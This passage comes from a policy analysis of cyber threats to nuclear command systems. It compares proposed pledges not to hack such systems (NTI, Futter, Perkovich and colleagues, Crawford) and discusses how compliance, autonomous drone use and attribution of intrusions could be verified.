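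The rise in attacks is weaker evidence that voluntary norms have failed than Cuba claims, because the norms cover what states do and many of the attackers are criminals. A government breaks the norm on the use of its territory only if it *knowingly* lets them operate there, which is hard to prove when anyone can download a capable AI model and run it on rented computers in several countries. A binding treaty between states would face the same difficulty.

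### What a broken norm can still do

Russia's behaviour is some of the best evidence that the norms still have influence. After Ukraine accused it of attacking civilian infrastructure, Russia's delegate denied this and said that Ukraine had violated the norms "in the most glaring manner". He could have replied that the norms are voluntary and Russia was free to ignore them. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when it held that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct by claiming an exception to it. Russia's denial is weaker confirmation than such an excuse, because Russia may simply want to avoid sanctions.

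The norms also give other governments a shared basis for responding to cyberattacks. In mid-July 2026 the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over cyberattacks, according to Kommersant. When small states ask for help, they can also point to a standard that every UN member has endorsed.

The penalties have been light. Sanctions on a few officers harm a government little compared with what it could gain in a war by switching off its enemy's electricity. Both Volt Typhoon and the reported American operation in Russia's grid suggest that major powers want to keep this option. If they will not give it up in peacetime, the norms are unlikely to restrain them in a crisis.

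Better compliance would also make each remaining intrusion a stronger sign of war, which matters for nuclear risk. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 crises are about to become wars, and that hackers enter the other side's power grid in 45 of those 50 and in 570 of the 950 that would end peacefully. Only 45 of the 615 intrusions, or 7 per cent, would precede a war. If a norm reduced the 570 to 95, leaders would face far fewer intrusions, but 45 of the remaining 140, or 32 per cent, would precede a war.

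Leaders would be right to take each intrusion more seriously, but if they assumed it meant war, they would still be wrong about two times in three. A norm that states mostly obey therefore works best when states also have a quick way to ask each other about violations. The UN directory does not yet provide this for military networks.

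## Proposed pledges not to hack nuclear command systems

The UN norms do not cover hidden access to military networks, and no nuclear-armed states have publicly agreed on a rule about each other's nuclear command systems. Specialists have proposed several such rules, but they disagree most about spying. A government that stays out of its rivals' nuclear networks gives up information it may badly want, but breaking in only to look can alarm a rival as much as breaking in to attack.

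### What the victim of an intrusion has to guess

Hackers who can copy files from a network can usually damage it as well. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), the product of a three-year dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, quotes a veteran of such operations: "when you are in, you are in". The paper adds that even the people who design and run hacking tools are rarely certain what the tools will do. Officials who find them in their own network know less, and must decide quickly whether they are looking at a malfunction, an accident or the start of something worse.

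A government that discovers a hack may also blame the wrong country. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, hackers planted false clues in their malware to make it look North Korean, and investigators later traced it to Russia. In another operation, Russian hackers took over the tools of Iranian hackers and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries. Investigators had time to correct these mistakes, but a president who hears during a crisis that someone has broken into the warning system may not have time to find out who did it.

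A third danger is that the victim stops trusting its own weapons. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) reports that a hardware failure in 2010 cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming, about a ninth of the American land-based force, for nearly an hour. Had this happened during a confrontation with Russia, officers would have had to consider whether it was sabotage and whether the other 400 missiles would work. In the 580-player war game, similar doubts made teams more cautious but also led many to delegate or automate retaliation.

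Misjudgements between the United States and China could be especially bad, because each side sees its own hacking as less threatening than the other does. Chinese experts told their American counterparts that China's arsenal was too small to disarm the United States, even with help from hackers, and they assumed that American officials understood this. Chinese hackers might therefore think that spying on an American nuclear network is harmless, while American officials, who do not think China is weak in cyberspace, would see it as a grave threat. China has also built many more nuclear weapons since 2021, which makes its experts' assumption less safe.

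### Four proposals compared

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, held talks among American, British and Russian specialists from outside government between 2019 and 2021. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) recommends that the United States and Russia take six measures:

- stay out of each other's nuclear weapons and related systems, including those for delivery, command and warning;
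- look for ways to separate nuclear forces from conventional ones;
- keep improving the security of their own nuclear systems;
- communicate more during periods of tension;
- require the officials who can order nuclear use to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent;
- stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks.

The ban on interference rules out spying as well as sabotage, and it extends to known suppliers and warhead factories. Under the more modest measures on communication, Moscow and Washington would use their existing cyber hotline within hours of an incident and give notice of cyber exercises, as their navies do for some activities under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They would also share data on missile launches, so that an officer could check a warning against a list of expected tests. The two presidents agreed in 2000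 to open a joint centre in Moscow for that purpose, but it never began operating because of Russian worries about American missile defences and disputes over taxes and liability. NTI thinks a virtual centre might avoid some of these problems.

Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester, proposed a simpler moratorium in a 2018 paper in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow journal. The United States and Russia would declare each other's nuclear systems off limits to cyber attack and say how they would interpret any intrusion they found. Other nuclear-armed states could join later. Futter compares the idea with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the two countries' missile defences to make their relationship more predictable. It is unclear whether the moratorium would ban spying, because he writes mostly about attacks but also says everyone would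 be better off with no hackers inside these systems.

Perkovich and colleagues examined a formal commitment between the United States and China not to intrude into the "core" of each other's nuclear command systems, even to gather intelligence. Both governments would also take extra care that malware aimed at other networks did not spread to it. They also considered a separate promise to leave early-warning satellites alone. That promise could ban missile and laser attacks as well as hacking, or it could ban feeding a satellite false signals but allow jamming.

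The newest proposal is a voluntary code for all states, which Crawford (2026) drafts in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*. Six of its 15 rules restate existing law, and nine recommend good practice. She chose a voluntary code because governments keep their command systems secret and have become reluctant to sign security treaties. Under two of the rules, states should not attack or interfere with a nuclear-armed state's high command, or target its nuclear command system in reprisal for something else. Under two others, states should run their nuclear communications on dedicated networks and not use the technology in them elsewhere. None of the 15 rules mentions spying.

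| Proposal | States covered | Systems covered | Spying | In wartime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI | United States and Russia | Nuclear weapons, delivery, command and warning systems, and their suppliers | Barred | Does not apply |
| Futter | United States and Russia first, then other nuclear-armed states | Nuclear weapons and command systems | Unclear | Not specified |
| Perkovich and colleagues | United States and China | The core of the nuclear command system | Barred | One version lapses when fighting starts |
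| Crawford | All states, voluntarily | High command and nuclear command systems | Not mentioned | Applies |

Crawford's code is the only one of the four that clearly applies during a war, but that is also when it would be most demanding and governments would have the least reason to comply.

A peacetime ban on access to nuclear command systems may also limit hacking in wartime. Futter points out that hackers who want to stop a missile from launching would almost certainly need to break into the relevant systems long before anyone prepared to fire it. If both sides kept out in peacetime, neither would have much ready to use when a war began. By contrast, a ban only on attacks would let each side prepare fully in advance and break the rule only when it carried out an attack.

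Crawford models the proposal on the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which 144 states have promised to announce missile launches and report each year on their missile policies. The code shows that nuclear powers will sometimes accept voluntary limits, since the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India have subscribed, though China has not. A code on hacking would be harder to verify, because satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch but not a hack.

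### The value of knowing what a rival is doing

Governments have good reasons to want access to a rival's nuclear networks. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) says they want to gather intelligence in peacetime and to be able to attack nuclear forces in war, though he notes that access is hard to gain.

Some of this intelligence could prevent a war. Suppose satellites show Russian mobile missiles leaving their garrisons during a crisis. Russia may be preparing to fire them, or it may be dispersing them so that an enemy cannot destroy them on the ground. The vehicles look the same in both cases, but the orders would differ, so a spy who could read the orders might reassure a frightened president. Perkovich and colleagues accept that such intelligence may sometimes be the only way to tell a defensive alert from an offensive one.

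NTI disagrees, at least for the United States and Russia. It argues that losing this intelligence would not seriously harm either government's strategic calculations, because it is unlikely to settle a decision. This argument has some merit, since no sensible president would stake the country's survival on one hacked message that the other side might have planted. Both countries also have satellites, listening stations and human spies, which the pledge would not affect.

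But NTI's participants finished their talks in 2021, when the New START treaty still limited American and Russian nuclear forces and required the two countries to exchange data about them. The treaty expired in February 2026, so each government now has fewer official sources of information about the other's forces and more reason to steal that information.

Whether a ban on spying on nuclear command systems would lower the risk of war depends on how often an intrusion would reassure the government that carried it out, and how often the victim would discover it at a dangerous moment. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has figures for either. The case for a ban seems stronger for systems that issue launch orders than for systems that track forces, because a victim has more to fear from an intruder in the launch systems, and a government worried about an alert can learn most of what it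 needs to know from other sources.

### Networks that states will not list

A promise to stay out of nuclear networks requires some way of knowing which networks are nuclear. Perkovich and colleagues suggest three:

Under a shared description, both governments would agree in general terms on what is off limits, such as command posts, warning radars and the links between them. This option reveals the least about their systems, but hackers inside a military communications network may be unable to tell whether it carries launch orders.

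One approach is for each government to list some of its own systems as off limits. If it leaves one out, the other side may enter that system by mistake without breaking the pledge. But listing its most important networks would also show the other side the best targets.

Under a **notify-and-withdraw** pledge, a government that finds the other's hackers in one of its core systems tells the other government, which then withdraws them. Neither government lists its core systems beforehand. If the accused government was not responsible, it can help find out who was.

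Rivals can exchange lists of sites they promise not to attack, as India and Pakistan have done every January since 1992, including after they fought in 1999. Their 1988 agreement bars attacks on each other's nuclear facilities, and PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons* counts it among the few arms control arrangements still in effect. However, it covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material. Satellites can photograph these large buildings, so listing them reveals less than listing computer networks would.

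The notify-and-withdraw option also has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement has no end date. The United States and China have no similar agreement.

Notifying the intruder reveals that the victim has found the malware and that the network matters, so a government might prefer to watch the hackers quietly and learn what they want. That may be sensible in peacetime, but in a crisis, a quick withdrawal after a complaint would be one of the few pieces of evidence that the intruder did not mean to attack.

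Equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses makes all three options harder. The Pentagon is linking the sensors and communications of its services into one system, which American officials have said will be "intertwined" with nuclear command. China's Rocket Force has both conventional and nuclear missiles and may command them through the same network. Russia's warning radars also track satellites (Carnegie Endowment, 2018), so an enemy might want to disable the radars to protect its own spacecraft. Each government would therefore want its own shared networks protected, but not those of other countries.

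NTI recommends separating nuclear from conventional command systems where possible and cutting links to civilian power grids and satellite navigation, though it acknowledges that complete separation would be expensive. Separation would make any pledge much easier to keep, because a hacker who wanted only to hinder conventional forces could avoid nuclear systems. But it would take many years, and the Pentagon is currently integrating the two more closely.

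### Sabotage of missile and nuclear programmes

Under such a pledge, the United States could not use against nuclear command systems the kind of cyberattack it reportedly used against an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In that operation, called Olympic Games, malware now known as Stuxnet infected the plant's equipment and damaged its centrifuges. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so this was not an attack on a nuclear command system, but it shows that malware can be hard to control. Stuxnet spread from the plant to computers in many countries, which is how outsiders discovered it in 2010.

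North Korea is a closer case. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on its missile programme in 2014. Many of its test missiles then failed. The Musudan missile failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes*, treats the American effort as established, but it is unclear whether it worked. Futter says only that it is "at least possible" that American hackers caused some of the failures. New missiles often fail without sabotage, and North Korea was testing immature designs at an unusual pace. In 2017 it switched to a different engine and successfully flew missiles that could reach the United States. If sabotage caused the earlier failures, it delayed the programme by a year or two at most.

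Other countries have to plan for the possibility that it did work. In 2016 the Pentagon described the general approach to Congress as stopping missiles "left of launch", meaning before anyone fires them. Futter contrasts this with ordinary missile defence. Russia and China could count the 44 long-range interceptors that the United States had in Alaska and California and build enough missiles to get past them, but they cannot count the vulnerabilities that American hackers may have found in their command systems. Interceptors threaten only missiles in flight, whereas an attack on central command could also stop submarines and mobile launchers from receiving orders. A government that fears this may build more weapons than it needs or loosen its control over them.

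The weak evidence that such hacking works may not make it easier for Washington to give up, since officials know more than the public about what worked. They may also want to keep the option against North Korea, even if they would give it up against Russia. NTI's text would allow this. The United States and Russia would promise not to interfere with each other's systems, or with those of other countries that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left in 2003. This exception makes agreement more likely but does not reduce the risk in North Korea, whose law already provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers its command system.

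### Breaches at American nuclear agencies

The United States has also been hacked. In December 2020 Politico reported that hackers had breached networks at the Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. The department said the hackers had reached only business networks. Washington later attributed the wider campaign, which affected thousands of organisations, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported another breach at the same agency, through a flaw in Microsoft software that Chinese hackers were exploiting around the world. The department said the breach affected very few systems.

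Neither breach is known to have reached nuclear command systems. Both would probably have violated NTI's pledge if Russia or China had been party to it, because that pledge covers the organisations that build and maintain the weapons. They would not have violated a pledge limited to the core of the command system.

The United States reacted mildly. In April 2021 it imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, partly for the earlier campaign. This suggests that a nuclear power can discover foreign spying on its warhead agency's business networks in peacetime without treating it as preparation for war, which supports the narrower pledge. If governments can tolerate such spying, a rule against it would use up bargaining effort and invite violations that weaken the more important promise about command systems.

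### Intruders who have made no promise

A pledge between two governments does not bind a third government, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. Futter thinks terrorists are more dangerous in one respect. A state that hacks a rival's nuclear forces generally wants to stop them from firing, while a terrorist might want to provoke a launch, for example by faking signs of an attack.

Perkovich and colleagues propose that the United States and China also take responsibility for hackers who work under their direction, operate from their territory or use tools they developed, and for allies over whom they have influence. American participants liked this idea, perhaps because they suspected China of using such hackers. Chinese participants doubted that it was feasible while relations were so poor. The commitment would be demanding for both countries. The United States would have to answer for what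 an ally did with American tools, and either country could have to answer for hackers anywhere who used tools stolen from it.

If two rivals trusted each other's promises not to hack nuclear command systems, each would have some reason to suspect someone else when it found an intruder, which would help in a crisis. If they did not trust those promises, the intruder would look like proof of bad faith, and a third party could more easily cause trouble between them. NTI and the American and Chinese experts therefore all propose combining restraint with a way for rivals to question each other quickly.

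### Approval at the level required for nuclear use

NTI's rule on approval may be the most practical of its six measures. In the United States, it would require the president to personally approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent. Perkovich and colleagues suggest a similar rule for deliberate attacks, by any means, on nuclear weapons and command systems. Leaders already reserve the decision to bomb such targets for themselves, but it is unclear whether they do the same for cyberattacks.

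The United States has moved away from such restraint. From 2012 the president had to approve any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, and White House officials rarely allowed one. According to Klare, Donald Trump replaced that order in 2018 with a secret one that lets senior commanders act under certain conditions without seeking further approval. They can also place malware in foreign networks for use if the United States later decides to retaliate. A commander who does this in a Russian or Chinese military network might reach a nuclear system without realising it.

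The main weakness of the approval rule is that someone has to know an operation could affect nuclear forces before sending it to the president. Cyber officers may know little about a rival's command system, and the few experts on that system may never hear about the operation. Perkovich and colleagues recommend several checks to close this gap, including a technical review of possible side effects and an assessment of how the target would react if it discovered the intrusion. A government could require all of these checks in secret, without any international agreement.

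Requiring high-level approval would not stop a leader who wanted to attack, as most teams with the cyber weapon did in the war game. The rule would mainly prevent intrusions that no leader had thought about, which seem likely to be more common than deliberate attacks on nuclear command. A president could still approve an intrusion if they thought the intelligence was worth the risk.

### Why American experts objected

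Chinese participants generally welcomed a pledge not to intrude. They thought the United States was able and willing to attack China's command networks, and that a pledge would reduce the pressure on China to build more weapons and keep them at higher alert. They also said China was unlikely to attack American nuclear command because it probably could not do so effectively. By this account, China could easily support a pledge because it would give up little and gain protection from a stronger opponent.

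Most of the American participants found the pledge unwise or impractical because they assumed that China would start any war, perhaps by attacking Taiwan or another U.S. partner, and they wanted to be able to limit China's use of missiles. They also doubted that China would keep such a promise.

Doubts about Chinese compliance would apply to almost any agreement on hacking. The wish to keep the option of hacking these systems in wartime is harder to overcome, because it means the United States values the same ability that China fears. A pledge that lapsed when fighting began would partly answer this second objection, but American planners would still lose the access they need to gain beforehand to make a wartime attack possible.

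The American experts preferred steps that their own government could take. Officials who run nuclear forces and officials who run cyber operations would secretly study together how malware might spread or how China might misread it, and then hold exercises. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, argue that neither country needs to wait for the other to act. As an interim measure, the joint paper suggests that leaders privately tell each other that they would see interference with nuclear command as a grave threat and know the other side would too. This would not forbid anything, but it would at least make it harder for China to assume that the United States regards Chinese spying as harmless.

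Russia and the United States had both proposed some version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for cyberspace, Vladimir Putin most publicly in September 2020. The Deep Cuts Commission's *“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2022) reports that cyber threats to nuclear forces apparently featured in the two countries' official talks on strategic stability in September 2021. The United States suspended those talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Tim Thies, who wrote the brief, recommends that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States start by jointly acknowledging the danger. He also recommends a slower launch posture, which would help even if a state broke its pledges not to hack.

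### Threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack

The United States has tried to protect its nuclear command system by threatening possible nuclear retaliation as well as by improving security. Its 2010 nuclear policy review did not name cyber attacks among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response. The 2018 review did, and gave attacks on nuclear command and warning systems as an example. It limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" but did not specify how much damage a cyber attack would have to do.

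That policy is still in force. Joe Biden's 2022 review aimed to move towards declaring that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. But Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, notes that it kept the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the government planned no new formal review and that the 2018 policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that the public policy would stay the same.

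The secret guidance on how the military would use nuclear weapons may change. Colby announced a review of it, which the government will not publish, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Two Democratic senators asked for a classified briefing on 24 November and want their questions answered by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

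Supporters of the present policy think vagueness is useful. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) recommends that the United States keep some ambiguity about what would trigger a nuclear response. An enemy that does not know where the limit is may stay well away from it. By threatening a nuclear response, the United States also warns leaders who think hacking is less escalatory than bombing that Washington might see no difference.

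Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who co-chairs NTI, said in response to the 2018 review that using nuclear weapons to deter cyber attacks broadly "does not make any sense". One problem is identifying the attacker. A government that was 90 per cent sure who had hacked its warning system would still have a 1 in 10 chance of retaliating against the wrong country. Another problem, according to Perkovich and colleagues, is that if China fears the United States might respond to a hack with nuclear weapons, it has more reason to spy on American nuclear forces for signs of an imminent strike. American officials who discover the spying may then strengthen their threats.

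The threat of a nuclear response probably has some value against a deliberate attempt to disable nuclear command during a war, because the victim would have a good idea who was responsible and the attacker would have to take the threat seriously. The threat is much less useful against a quiet intrusion in peacetime. Few people would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over spying, and criminals or terrorists may not care.

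NTI's participants reached a similar compromise. They want both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely affect nuclear command or warning systems. Most spying would not be severe enough to fall under the exception. But a government whose warning system has just failed may be unable to tell how severe the attack is.

Russia's doctrine contains a comparable threat, since it allows for nuclear use after an attack on infrastructure that a nuclear response depends on. Either country could narrow its policy alone by saying publicly that it would not treat an intrusion as an attack unless it had done serious damage. A change made only in the Pentagon's secret guidance would not reassure Moscow or Beijing, because neither would know about it.

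## How compliance could be checked

A government that keeps its hackers out of a rival's launch network, or makes a person approve every drone attack, will want evidence that the rival is doing the same. Nuclear arms control could provide that because missiles and bombers are large and take years to build, but a drone's software and a hacker's tools can't be seen from outside and can change in minutes.

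### What inspectors could count

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on at most 700 missiles and bombers. Each missile and bomber carried its own identifying number. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that American satellites could look for it. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors at a missile base chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the two governments exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year.

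Instruments can often distinguish weapons that look alike. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Inspectors could not tell the two apart from outside, so they measured the neutrons coming from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Physical evidence can also be inconclusive. In June 2020 the organisation that monitors nuclear tests detected two tiny seismic events more than 100 km from China's former test site but could not determine their cause from the data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. But a large violation is hard to hide. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States could still judge, without inspectors, that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit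 during parts of 2024 (Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

### Why drones and malware are different

Inspectors could count drones, but that would not show whether a person decides on each attack, which may depend on one software setting. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if a military let foreigners read its code, it could load a different version after they left. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb racks and guns. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote, and he thinks they will not give them up.

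Inspectors might not need to see as much of the code. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests that they examine only the software that releases the weapons and a checkpoint that filters the commands reaching it. They would assume that AI might control everything else. A drone would pass if a command to fire could come only from a person's controls. However, most existing weapons would need to be redesigned to allow this kind of inspection. In a war like the one in Ukraine, engineers also change drone software so often that an approval would soon be out of date.

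Investigators can also look for signs of autonomy in combat. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) lists reactions too fast for a human, hundreds of drones adapting together to events, and wreckage with no equipment for receiving commands. But a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and a fast reaction suggests autonomy without proving it. A United Nations report in 2021 said a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way. A record of who ordered the attack would have helped settle the dispute.

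Compliance is even harder to check for cyber weapons. A missile works just as well after an inspection, but showing inspectors an exploit, a technique for using a flaw in software, may make it useless because the other side can then repair the flaw. States therefore keep their exploits secret, at some risk to themselves. EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency, leaked in 2017, and hackers then used it in attacks around the world.

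*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for states to compare their stockpiles of exploits without revealing them. Each state lists its exploits in a standard format that gives the product, the type of weakness and the vulnerable function. An encrypted calculation then identifies only the entries held by at least two states. Those states have a reason to report the flaw to the manufacturer, since a rival that knows about it may already have protected itself.

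Comparing states' stockpiles of exploits could reduce the number of dangerous flaws in ordinary software, but it would do little to protect nuclear command systems. A state could leave out its best exploits without anyone knowing. Two stockpiles would also be unlikely to contain the same exploit against one country's specialised launch network.

### A sealed record of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann belong to a group of scientists who campaign against autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of weapons beforehand. Gubrud explains in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) that proving a weapon cannot act alone may be impractical, but a state may be able to prove that a person ordered a particular attack.

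Under the proposed scheme, a state would record every attack by a remotely operated weapon and keep the record secret. An international treaty organisation would hold only a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short code calculated from the file. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one word or a two-hour video. The same file always gives the same code, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a video from its code or to make a second video with the same code.

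Suppose a navy's uncrewed boat fires a missile on an operator's orders.

| Time | What happens | What the equipment or organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | An operator on shore studies the boat's video and selects a ship | The video, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander |
| 14:02:31 | The operator orders the boat to fire | A "glass box" at the console, so called because its design is public, stores the record's hash and the time |
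| 14:02:32 | The boat fires, and the console sends it the hash | A second glass box on the boat stores that hash, the time of firing and a hash of the boat's own data |
| Weeks later | Inspectors visit and copy the contents of both boxes | The treaty organisation has the hashes and times, and the navy still has the records |
| Eight months later | Another state alleges that software chose the target, so the organisation asks for the records | The organisation calculates their hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds |

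If the hashes match, nobody has altered the records since the attack. The times show that the order came before the shot, and the console's hash in the boat's box shows that the console and the boat were in contact. The organisation could examine randomly chosen attacks or respond to suspicions. Altmann suggests that it look into a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

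### How a state could cheat

A matching hash proves that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false from the start. A navy could let software choose the target and send the order through the console while it filmed an actor pressing buttons. Inspectors with access to the boat's sensor data might notice that its timing didn't match the video, but a careful state could fake both.

A more common form of cheating may be for an operator to approve every target the software suggests after a second's glance. The resulting record would be genuine, but it would show how long the operator looked, so a treaty that set a minimum time or required certain information on the screen could make such cheating harder.

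A state could also keep some drones outside the scheme. If a ship's owner reported an attack at 14:02 and the organisation had no hash for that minute, somebody would have to explain the gap. This check works less well for a submarine that disappears without witnesses. The scheme is also poorly suited to drones that lose contact with their console, as underwater ones often do.

Militaries would object that an enemy who stole the organisation's database could learn when and how often they had attacked. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would get only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes, not of the times recorded beside them. Long delays before each download would reduce this problem.

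The scheme is also slow. Altmann expects a state to hand over its records after some months, though probably not much more than a year, because the information must first lose its military value. The records could still expose a government that has been breaking a treaty, but they would arrive far too late to calm a crisis.

A faster, voluntary version might help with accidents. In the invented clash at the shoal, one navy's software mistook sun glint for a missile. If a neutral country had received a hash of the boat's sensor data within seconds, the navy could have released the data that evening to show that its boat had made a mistake. The other government would have known that the data had not been changed since the hash was sent, although it would still have had to trust the sensors. Altmann proposes something similar as a confidence-building measure for states without a treaty, with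 a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the scheme. Altmann wrote in 2024 that it still needed development, simulations and a systematic study of cheating, followed by hardware trials in which states would have to take part.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies similar methods to declarations about warheads, and notes that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested them for conventional forces in Europe as early as 1990. A navy could likewise commit each day to a hidden list of its armed drones' locations, then reveal a few entries when asked.

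*AUDITA* (2026) develops tamper-evident records for groups of AI agents. It builds on an earlier system, PeerReview, in which computers sign every message they send and witnesses audit the logs. The logs provide evidence of a computer's misbehaviour and can also be used to disprove false accusations. In a drone swarm, a forged log from one drone would contradict its neighbours' logs. But one military would own the whole swarm and could forge all the logs together, so hashes of the logs would still have to reach an outsider quickly.

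### Tracing an intrusion to a government

Checking a pledge not to hack nuclear command systems requires evidence of who was behind an intrusion. Investigators compare the intruder's code with malware from earlier operations and trace the servers that controlled it. They also look at the hackers' working hours, the language settings on their computers and their choice of targets. A skilled intruder can fake much of this evidence, as Russian hackers did at the 2018 Winter Olympics.

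Spying on the hackers gives better evidence. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in their corridor. This access allowed the Dutch to warn the United States about an attack while it was under way. Such evidence is hard to fake, but a government can't easily publish it, because the hackers would then find and cut off its access.

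The delay before the United States publicly blamed a government has varied a great deal:

| Attack | When it became known | When Washington formally blamed a government | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| Viasat satellite network, used by Ukraine's military | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 (Russia) | 75 days |
| SolarWinds espionage campaign | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 (Russia) | 4 months |
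| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 (Russia) | 7½ months |

Governments usually conclude who was responsible before they say so publicly, so these delays overstate how long leaders go without an answer. The United States may have identified Sony's attackers quickly because, according to *The New York Times*, it had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Even so, 25 days is nearly twice the length of the Cuban missile crisis, so leaders in a crisis would probably have to guess who was responsible.

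### Breaches that a state can find for itself

A pledge against cyber intrusion is partly self-verifying, which gives it an advantage over a rule on drones. A state can check whether the other side is complying by searching its own networks, so it needs no foreign inspectors and reveals nothing to the other side.

The confidence a search provides depends on the defenders' ability to detect intruders. From March 2020, hackers in the SolarWinds campaign hid their code in updates to widely used software. A private security company, FireEye, discovered it that December, after many US government agencies had installed the updates without noticing anything wrong. Nuclear command networks are presumably smaller and better guarded, but outsiders cannot tell how much better guarded they are.

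Time favours the defenders to some extent. Futter expects that an intruder would have to break in long before a war, which would give the defenders many chances to find it. If, hypothetically, they had a 40 per cent chance of finding it each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of staying undetected for one year but only about a 22 per cent chance of staying undetected for three. The real chance of staying undetected would fall more slowly, because a method that fools the defenders once may fool them again.

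A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system may not know who was responsible. Even if it does, it may keep quiet to protect its methods of detection. A public accusation would also reveal that the system had been vulnerable, which might encourage an enemy or frighten an ally. A violation of the pledge could therefore go unpunished.

### Whether a rule is useful if nobody can check it

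Some critics think rules that are not enforced are worse than none. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee said that unenforceable arms agreements with Russia served only to undermine American security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations, and keeps its own promises long after its opponents have broken theirs. The history of the INF Treaty gives this argument some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

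Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator quoted by Mittelsteadt, proposed that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. This standard is more useful than perfect detection. Satellite monitoring of missile silos could usually meet it. The Gubrud–Altmann scheme would probably fail it in a short war, since a navy could switch its drones to autonomous attack on the first day and win before anyone requested the records.

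States often accept rules with no checks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile. Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful, noting that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without inspections. Those are easy cases, because an army that gives up blinding lasers loses very little. A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but no such inspection has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

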